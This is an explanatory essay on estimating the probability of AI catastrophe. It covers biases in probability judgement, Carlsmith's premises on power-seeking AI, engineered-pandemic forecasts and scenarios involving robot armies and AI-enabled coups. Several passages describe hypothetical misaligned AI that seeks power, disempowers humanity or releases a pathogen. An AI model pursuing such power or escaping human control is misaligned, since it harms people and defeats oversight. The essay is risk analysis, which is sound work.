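People don't always exaggerate whatever they are judging. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that a patient would survive his hospital stay, and another group for the chance that the same patient would die, the average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost exactly 100%. Instead, people underestimate possibilities that the question leaves unnamed. The researchers therefore advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. A P(doom) list that gives superintelligence a page and misuse a single word doesn't follow this advice.

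### How the layout of a list changes the total

Vivid scenarios can also seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the result it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Slovic and colleagues warned that just discussing an improbable hazard may make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example was genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists drew attention to hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Smith's story of the angry teenager is this kind of scenario. Someone who raises their figure after reading it should ask which fact in it was new to them.

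The number of entries also affects people's estimates. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch of the fault tree seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied this tendency, now called partition dependence, in 2005. People spreading probability over several categories tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. They start near 50% each with two categories and near 20% each with five.

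The effect on the grid could be large. It has sixteen cells and a residual, so if a person adds one line for "no catastrophe", seventeen of the eighteen lines are catastrophes. Equal shares would give a 94% chance of catastrophe. Nobody would accept that figure, but even a slight pull toward it distorts the estimate. If a person's actual view is 5% and their answer puts 90% of its weight on that view and 10% on equal shares, they will say 13.9%. With only two lines, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the same pull would produce 9.5%.

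People also tend to stop at a convenient minimum when they assign small probabilities. Many feel that 0.5% is already a dismissive answer, but sixteen cells at 0.5% add up to about 8%. A person filling in the grid has to be willing to write 0.01%. Merging cells, in step 4, also helps because it leaves fewer of these minimums to add together.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples of a category made no difference, while naming untypical ones reduced its judged probability. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". They attribute this to people reading the description narrowly and thinking of the named diseases instead of heart disease and cancer.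 Support theory, in its original form, could not account for this reduction. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also found conditions in which people's figures for the parts added up to less than 100%.

Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, then varied how similar the examples were. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, diverse examples produced higher estimates overall than similar ones. People thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", though both phrases cover all of Europe. The residual is therefore best described with a few varied and fairly plausible examples, or none. Someone who illustrates "everything else" with an implausible example, such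 as an AI that hypnotises the world's leaders, will probably set its probability too low.

Writing a small probability beside each cause can also lower people's estimate of the total. In *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), 376 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They then marked how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56 when the text mentioned one kind of flea and 61 when it listed seven, which replicates the usual unpacking effect. But when the text also gave a probability for each kind of flea, such as 8%, the average fell to 48. In another experiment, a drug that caused headaches in 70% of people seemed less likely to cause one when the researchers added a second mechanism affecting 0.001%.

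A person who gives the scenarios probabilities such as 0.3%, 1% and 0.5% may feel that the whole risk is negligible. Arithmetic corrects this impression, because the total must be at least as large as the largest probability.

Because these effects pull in different directions, no fixed correction will cancel them. A person can instead estimate the same thing under two layouts and look into any difference. Suppose someone gives 3% to misuse as a whole, and a week later gives its four cells 1.5%, 1%, 1% and 1.5%, or 5% in all. If nothing relevant has happened in that week, the extra two points come from the list. The increase may be justified if the cell for robot forces reminded the person of a danger they had overlooked. But if they had already considered all four cells and each just looked too important for a smaller number, they should go back to something nearer 3%. According to *Support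 Theory*, the parts exceed the whole by less when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so it also helps to ask in how many of 1,000 worlds like this one each pathway would occur.

### Long chains of stages

Estimates of a catastrophe's probability usually rise when it is divided into alternative routes, but tend to fall when one route is divided into stages that must all happen. The best-known estimate that uses stages is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 because they seek power nobody meant them to have. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

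| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
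| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six figures multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He called the estimate highly unstable and warned that he was assigning subjective probabilities to imprecise claims in an argument with many steps. He included an appendix to guard against problems that the number of steps might cause. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had gone above 10%.

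The main danger is what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person makes almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages. People are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, and overlook ways of reaching the end that skip a stage. Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute that forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The method was at fault because a candidate who has already survived four stages must be much stronger than Silver first believed, and should get well over 50% at the fifth.

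Slight caution at every stage lowers the total considerably, because the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith but lowered each of his figures by a tenth would get 2.7%, about half his total. Someone who never assigns any stage more than 90% cannot get a total above 53% from six stages, or 28% from twelve, even for an event that is nearly certain.

Carlsmith's revision from 5% to 10% could come from an average change of seven points in each of his six premises, since six premises at 61% give about 5% and six at 68% give about 10%. In odds, the revision is an increase of about 2.1 times, which is smaller than the fourfold swing Paul Christiano reported between his own answers on different days. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, reviewers who applied Carlsmith's framework gave estimates that differed by a factor of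 about a million.

Yudkowsky's warning is a reason to check a chain, but a poor reason to ignore a low product. Estimating in stages also keeps people from being carried away by a good story, since each added event makes the story less probable even as it makes it more convincing. A fair check is to estimate the chain again with fewer stages. Carlsmith's last four premises multiply to just under 10%, which is his implied probability of catastrophe if people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so. A reader who accepts his estimate for each premise but directly puts that probability at 25% is being inconsistent. They may have set one of the stages too low, or they may have overlooked the points at which people could step in when they answered directly. They should find out which before settling on a figure.

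Carlsmith said explicitly that he was examining one specific worry among many. His figure covers only the misaligned row of the grid, with permanent disempowerment, by any means, as the endpoint. A person who adopts 5% or 10% as their whole P(doom) leaves out the risks in the other three rows.

### The dispute over focusing on superintelligence

Smith thinks superintelligence gets too much of the attention, and *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* makes a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy. Assuming that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match humans at most mental work) by 2070, it puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 12%, half of it from routes in which people never lose control of an AI.

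The calculation starts from two Metaculus forecasts as of May 2023. They gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives 17%. Dividing that by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 26% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. The essay then splits the 26% using a tree of scenarios that vary in how fierce the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several lead the field, and whether those systems are aligned.

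| Outcome, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Loss of control | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AI-related catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

(Some totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

The 26% is probably too high for a probability conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. Dividing by 65% assumes that every AI catastrophe before 2100 would happen in a world where AGI arrives by 2070, but a terrorist might cause one with a weaker system, or AGI might arrive in 2080. This doesn't affect the even split, because a smaller total would reduce every entry in proportion.

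The split depends instead on how often humanity would fail to recover. The essay's figures imply that 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes would be permanent, against 36% of the others, and the second figure is at least 20% in every scenario. The essay justifies this by saying that engineered pandemics and nuclear wars seem "somewhat devastating", which is weak support for such an important number. Pandemics and wars usually leave survivors who can rebuild. If only 10% of the other catastrophes were permanent, they would contribute 1.7 percentage points of existential risk, and loss of control would account for 77% of the total.

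But the bottom row applies to forecasts of the death of more than 10% of people, and there the other routes make up 65% of the risk whether or not humanity recovers. Focusing on superintelligence is therefore much easier to defend when forecasting extinction than when forecasting mass death. Christiano's estimate fits this pattern, since nearly half of his probability of mass death involved no takeover.

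Specialists don't agree on a single leading scenario either. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause if AI had led to an existential catastrophe. The researchers disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems escaping human control, one involved war and one involved misuse. Given what Fox and Clemen found, dividing the scenarios this way may have shifted some probability towards loss of control.

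People who worry mainly about superintelligence respond to such lists by arguing that a system far more intelligent than humans would find some way to defeat them, so it hardly matters whether anyone can name the way in advance. They often compare this to chess, where a beginner can't predict a top program's moves but can safely predict that it will win.

The reply is largely right about the misaligned row, for a system that powerful. If one means failed, the system could use another, so a person should estimate the probability of the row as a whole rather than adding up estimates for each cell. This also avoids inflating the total simply because the row has many cells. The reply doesn't establish that anyone will build such a system, or that harming people would be one of its goals, which is the step Smith doubts.

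The reply also fails for the other rows, where the means matter a great deal. A terrorist with an obedient AI can do only what that AI and the available equipment allow. Suppose every company and laboratory that can make a virus to order began screening its orders perfectly. Someone who had given 3% to misuse, mostly through a pathogen made to order, might cut that to 1%, but a 3% estimate for a superintelligence should hardly change, because a system capable of defeating humanity would have other ways to do it.

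## Estimating the engineered-pandemic pathway

Nobody is known to have killed 100,000 people with a biological weapon, so the chance that AI helps someone cause a far deadlier pandemic can't come from counting past cases. A person has to build it from smaller judgements: how often people would cause large epidemics without AI, how much AI changes that, and how many of those epidemics would grow to the chosen endpoint. In symbols,

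yearly risk due to AI = (r₁ × s₁) − (r₀ × s₀)

where r is the chance that people cause a large epidemic in a given year, and s is the share of such epidemics that reach the endpoint. The subscript 1 stands for a world with advanced AI and 0 for a world without it. The subtraction is there because a pandemic that would have happened anyway doesn't belong in P(doom).

The worked figures below are for an engineered pandemic that kills more than 10% of people between January 2027 and the end of 2050, a period of 24 years. They cover the grid's pathogen column except for the misaligned cell, because a superintelligence that releases a virus belongs in the estimate for superintelligence.

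### The baseline

Successful biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says this is because most people have no wish to commit mass murder, and the few who do seldom have the expertise. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people who work on biological risk often mention Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

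The most detailed forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters (people with top accuracy records on short-range questions). *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

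That figure is slightly too high for r₀, because it includes whatever help from AI the experts already expected by 2028. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only individuals and very small groups, and puts the yearly chance that they start an epidemic at 0.15% without further AI progress. The median also doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. When the institute put a similar question to another panel later in 2025, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

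Anyone borrowing a baseline should check what event it describes. In October 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a 7% crowd forecast for a "high consequence" event due to human bioengineering before 2030. That is about 1.7% a year, nearly six times the experts' figure, but the question also covers outbreaks among animals and plants.

### What AI adds

Williams and colleagues then asked the experts how the 0.3% would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The median expert estimated that the yearly risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong.

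Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, when the institute checked with SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test. Later models have stayed at that level or above. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that, as of May 2026, individual experts averaged 22% and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

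The experts' estimate has not necessarily risen to 1.5%. Somebody who believed the conditional forecast, and learned only that its condition had come true, would move to 1.5%. But the experts also learned that AI could pass the test five years early, while it was still poor at many other things, which may mean the test is a weaker sign of practical skill than they had assumed. The institute's later panel, made up mostly of the same kind of specialists, also suggests that experts as a group did not move to 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists months after o3 had passed. The panel's median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though its question was broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

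That survey was prompted by the best experiment so far on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together modelled making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

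Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, AI could have hindered people or helped them substantially. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on most of the intermediate steps. These results are hard to reconcile with a fivefold effect from mid-2025 models, but are consistent with a modest one.

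Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was 27% success with AI and 12% without, so the panel overestimated both the beginners' own ability and the AI's help. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. When 65 of the 77 panelists answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is equivalent to treating the trial as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about two thirds.

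A small revision was right, because the trial tested the models of 2025 and the forecast was for 2028. Since then the case for extrapolating from the trial has weakened. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice. Many people had blamed the poor results on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice and that a chatbot can't pass on in text. If wrong answers were a large part of the problem, better models should remove that part, and the same paper found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had already argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried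 out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

The test scores are a reason to raise r₁, how often people succeed in causing a large epidemic, and the trial is a reason to lower it. The trial deserves more weight for what it measured, because it observed people working in a real laboratory. Its result also fits with that of beginners who took the virology test with AI help. They averaged only 28%, about half of what the models score alone, so people evidently fail to get much of a model's knowledge out of it by asking. That is less reassuring now that agents can do more of the work without being asked at each step. But the trial gave its participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find without being noticed.

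AI companies' own safety thresholds are weaker evidence than they sound. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. A cautious company would say this whether the true effect was large or merely hard to measure, so the likelihood ratio isn't far above 1. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic went further in September 2026, stating that models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, and that its more capable newer models need tighter rules. The distinction matters because beginners with AI could make known dangers more frequent, but skilled people are more likely to make something worse than nature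 has produced, so helping them would raise s₁.

In the same report, Anthropic described about 35 potentially concerning research efforts found in 30 days of activity. This count doesn't show how often people try to make bioweapons, because vaccine researchers would produce a similar one even if there were no bioterrorists. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* notes that the people in the published cases were working scientists, and that Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of them intended harm.

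### Safeguards

The experts thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. Williams and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. Together, the two precautions removed about nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline.

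The world has only partly met those conditions. The experts were also asked to assume that companies kept the most capable models closed, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections, and that all major economies required screening. In July 2026, Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* described American screening as voluntary. Gammack works for a company that sells synthetic DNA, and wanted Congress to make the rules binding. The US government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article that Homeland Security Newswire listed in November. Someone who uses the 0.4% figure is therefore predicting that other countries will follow and that open models will stay well behind closed ones, and should give a probability for that as well.

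### From one year to 24

If the yearly chance p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of at least one epidemic in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance | Origin of the figure | Chance of at least one by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Later panel, after the novice trial | 4.7% |
| 0.3% | Median expert, no condition | 7.0% |
| 0.4% | AI helps many non-experts, with both safeguards | 9.2% |
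| 0.7% | Later panel, if a new trial shows a fivefold benefit from AI | 15.5% |
| 1.5% | Median expert, if AI matches top virologists | 30.4% |

Simply multiplying 1.5% by 24 gives 36%, which is too high because it counts a future with two epidemics twice.

The forecasters were asked about 2028, so the last column depends on the reader's own assumption that 2028 is typical of the years to 2050. Over that time AI will make attacks easier, but it will also speed up vaccines and outbreak detection, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

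Uncertainty about the yearly figure can also change the result substantially. Suppose somebody's 1.5% combines a 10% chance that attacks become easy, with a yearly risk of 15%, and a 90% chance that they remain practically impossible. The average is still 1.5% a year, but the chance of an epidemic by 2050 drops to just under 10%, because all the risk is concentrated in the case where attacks become easy. Before applying the formula, a person should ask whether a steady 1.5% risk or a split like this one is closer to what they believe.

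### From 100,000 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The 30% chance by 2050 is for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is far below the threshold for doom. That threshold, a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 million people, or about 8,000 times as many. COVID killed far more than 100,000 people and also fell short of it.

Going from 100,000 deaths to 800 million takes about 3.9 tenfold increases. For the next table, we assume that with each tenfold increase in deaths, the same fraction of the remaining epidemics reaches the higher toll. We also assume that AI raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% but doesn't change how deadly the epidemics are.

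| Fraction of epidemics that grow tenfold | Share that kill a tenth of humanity | Chance by 2050 that AI causes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 3 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.19% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.013% | 0.004% |

The values in the last column vary about 500-fold, even though every row uses the experts' most alarming figure for AI. Few people could say confidently whether the right fraction is one in three or one in five, and that choice alone changes the answer sevenfold.

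A 2022 forecasting tournament helps somewhat with this estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk, and asked them about disasters up to 2100. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports these medians for genetically engineered pathogens.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
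|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of people die within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

Dividing each row by the one above gives the conditional probability of each step. If an engineered pathogen kills 1% of people, the superforecasters' figures imply a 20% chance that it kills 10%, close to the 29% implied by the experts' figures. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one forecaster believed.

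The superforecasters also expected 0.19 biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, counting attacks by both governments and other groups. Their 4% chance of an engineered pathogen killing 1% of people by 2100 is equivalent to about 1.5% by 2050 at a constant rate. Dividing that 1.5% by 0.19 implies that roughly 8% of such attacks would kill 1% of people. A fifth of those, or about 1.5% of all such attacks, would kill 10%, which is close to the "1 in 3" row. This estimate is probably a little high, because the 4% also includes engineered pathogens that escape from laboratories and the 0.19 doesn't.

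The biological risk experts' answers can't be used this way because their median forecast for attacks on that scale was zero. Yet they put the probability of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 3%. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that they were considering other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

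Righetti's model gives a much lower share for lone attackers. If one of their attacks causes an epidemic, Righetti expects about 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. Doom here means the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 80 times the top of that range. In this model AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% by helping more people with the laboratory work and planning, but the number of deaths per epidemic stays the same. Eleven reviewers who worked through the same model arrived at somewhat lower figures, from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti estimates the added risk at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which is serious, but hardly any of it counts toward P(doom).

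AI adds much more risk if it also helps people find or design worse pathogens. With a baseline of 0.3% a year for an epidemic, and 0.5% of epidemics killing a tenth of humanity, raising the annual chance to 1.5% adds 0.14 percentage points to the risk of such a death toll by 2050. If AI also raises the share of epidemics that deadly to 2%, it adds 0.68 points. Noah Smith's scenario, in which an AI designs many deadly viruses at once, depends almost entirely on this second effect. If AI adds epidemics at the experts' rate of 1.2% a year, more than a third of them would have to bring civilisation down to reach Smith's 10% for collapse. Otherwise, attacks would have to be far more frequent than the experts expect. The biologists who doubt that such viruses are possible are disputing s₁, and the novice trial provides almost no evidence on that question.

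### Collapse and extinction

The tournament's two groups disagree most about whether a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply about a 1% chance that it would, and the experts' imply 33%. As a result, the groups' estimates differ less than fourfold for the death of 10% of people but a hundredfold for extinction. The experts' figure deserves caution because only seven of them completed the final survey and the organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. The superforecasters' record is little help here either, because it comes from questions that resolve within a year or two.

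*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, describes a 2025 RAND study led by the article's author, Michael Vermeer. His team set out to show that AI could not conclusively threaten human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, without estimating how likely it was to try. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors but that a pandemic was a plausible, though extremely difficult, way to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

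The team also listed what an AI would need to succeed. It would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help it and keep its secret, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer adds that none of this could happen by accident. The grid's accident cell should therefore contribute next to nothing to extinction risk. The misuse cell should contribute little, since a terrorist would probably be dead or without electricity by the time anyone had to hunt down the survivors. Most of the extinction risk from pathogens is thus in the misaligned cell, which is part of the estimate for superintelligence.

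The best-known high estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he gave engineered pandemics about a 1 in 30 chance (3.3%) of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. His estimate covers pandemics with or without AI, so only part of it could count toward P(doom). It also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so it is closer to the tournament experts' 1% for extinction alone than it looks.

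Critics think Ord's figure is far too high. They point out that even the deadliest infections known to spread between people kill about 90% of those who catch them, while extinction would require killing more than 99.9999% of humanity. A pathogen with every property needed for that may not be biologically possible. Its makers would need to test it on a large scale without being caught, and very few groups want to kill everybody, themselves included. A successful quarantine in a single country would prevent extinction. Advances that help an attacker would also help the much larger number of people working on vaccines and treatments.

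These arguments against extinction are strong, and RAND's analysis supports the point about isolated survivors. But some of them depend on a chain of conditions and so risk the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone can design such a pathogen in secret, AI has already become extraordinarily good at biology, and past experience of testing may not apply.

The critics provide less evidence about collapse. They note that the Black Death killed up to half the people in parts of Europe, and that epidemics and conquest killed up to 90% in parts of Mesoamerica, without ending civilisation in either place. But most people in those societies grew food close to where they lived, and we can only guess whether cities that depend on power grids and long supply chains would cope with similar losses. The tournament's questions about pathogens concerned deaths, so they provide no figure for collapse. Anyone whose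 endpoint is collapse has to make their own estimate, and it would help to write down how many deaths they think it would take.

### A complete estimate

The next table combines these estimates in three cases. The low case assumes that safeguards work and that AI only makes known dangers more common. The middle case uses the later panel's figure for a fivefold benefit to beginners and the superforecasters' 1.5% for scale. The high case assumes that AI also makes the worst epidemics much deadlier. The extinction shares range from roughly the superforecasters' figure to the experts'.

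| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large epidemic without AI | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Yearly chance with AI | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Share that kill a tenth of humanity without AI | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share that do so with AI | 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% |
| **Chance by 2050 that AI causes one** | 0.002% | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| Share of those that kill everyone | 1% | 5% | 33% |
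| **Chance by 2050 of extinction this way** | 0.00002% | 0.007% | 1.1% |

Between the low and high cases, the yearly chance with AI differs less than fourfold, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity about 1,400-fold, and the chance of extinction nearly 50,000-fold. Most public argument about AI and biology is about the yearly chance, which affects the result least.

Someone who can't choose between the cases should average them rather than report the middle one. With weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, the average for a tenth of humanity is 0.3 × 0.002% + 0.5 × 0.14% + 0.2 × 3.4%, or about 0.75%. That is five times the middle case, and nine tenths of it comes from the high case. The most useful next step is to reconsider the 20% weight on the high case by asking biologists how likely AI is to produce pathogens much worse than any now known. The high case also needs a check against broader forecasts.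 In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5% probability to AI catastrophes of every kind by 2050, assuming rapid progress, and the high case would account for two thirds of that.

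## Estimating the autonomous-robot-force pathway

Unlike viruses, robots don't copy themselves and have to be built in factories, so the chance that armed robots kill a large part of humanity depends on how many exist, who commands them and who keeps them running. All three could change enormously within a few decades. Smith, who ranks robots well below viruses as a threat, called robotics "still fairly rudimentary" in February 2026.

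### Three events that people call a robot army

"Robot army" can mean armed machines that a misaligned AI takes control of, loyal machines that a small group uses to seize power, or autonomous weapons that turn a clash between states into all-out war. These scenarios belong in different cells of the grid and lead to different endpoints.

A misaligned AI could in principle reach any endpoint, but extinction would be the hardest. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks it would require self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that can run the mines, factories and power stations they depend on without human help. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when that might arrive. An AI that killed everyone before then would soon break down. Killing a tenth of humanity would require less self-sufficiency, because most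 of the people who maintain the machines would still be alive.

Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow them or at least stand aside, and machines built to obey one person would remove the risk that soldiers refuse. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a report on this danger in 2025. The forum post announcing it, *AI-enabled coups*, calls the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. The report is about someone seizing one country, but the post adds that similar dynamics could let someone take over the world.

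The most likely existential outcome of a coup is permanent disempowerment. A dictator wants people to rule, although one whose robots do all the work has less reason to keep them alive. Only India and China each have at least a tenth of humanity, so even killing everyone in any other single country would not cause mass death on that scale.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how a war between states might escalate. Leaders who want to look tough program "red lines" into their drone fleets. When one side crosses a line, the other side's fleet attacks automatically, which crosses a further line. Leaders who try to stop the process look weak at home. In this scenario the war kills almost everyone, which requires machines that keep fighting and receiving supplies after the countries behind them have fallen apart. Mass death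 or the collapse of civilisation is a more plausible endpoint.

In another of their scenarios, robotics companies fight governments, but most of the victims die of a pathogen that one company spreads by drone, so the death toll belongs in the grid's pathogen column.

### How many machines there are

Drones are the only machines of this kind that armies already use by the million. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Independent analysts in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026) put Ukrainian output at about 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026. Part of the gap may come from officials quoting factory capacity rather than actual output. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russian output at 1.2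 to 1.8 million a year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026).

These numbers, though large for a war, are small compared with what a global catastrophe would require. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, said that drone operations had contributed to about 167,000 Russian soldiers being killed or badly wounded in 2026. Outsiders can't easily verify such figures, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, nearly 5,000 times as many. If Ukraine used 2.5 million drones to cause those casualties, it used about 15 for each one, and at that rate 800 million casualties would take 12 billion drones. Civilians with no jammers or trenches would be easier targets, and an army can also kill by cutting off food. But many attack drones explode on their targets, so yearly output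 is more like a supply of ammunition than a standing army.

An army that had to hold cities and repair its own equipment would need more versatile machines, and few of those exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). Production is rising quickly. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about 19,100 according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), and over 22,000 according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). More than 60% of the robots in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, data collection and research.

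TechNode cites a projection of 500,000 humanoids a year in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to a March article in Fortune (2026). Banks that follow an industry tend to be optimistic about it. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) shows a crowd estimate, from only 23 people, of 3.47 million household humanoids sold in total before 2031.

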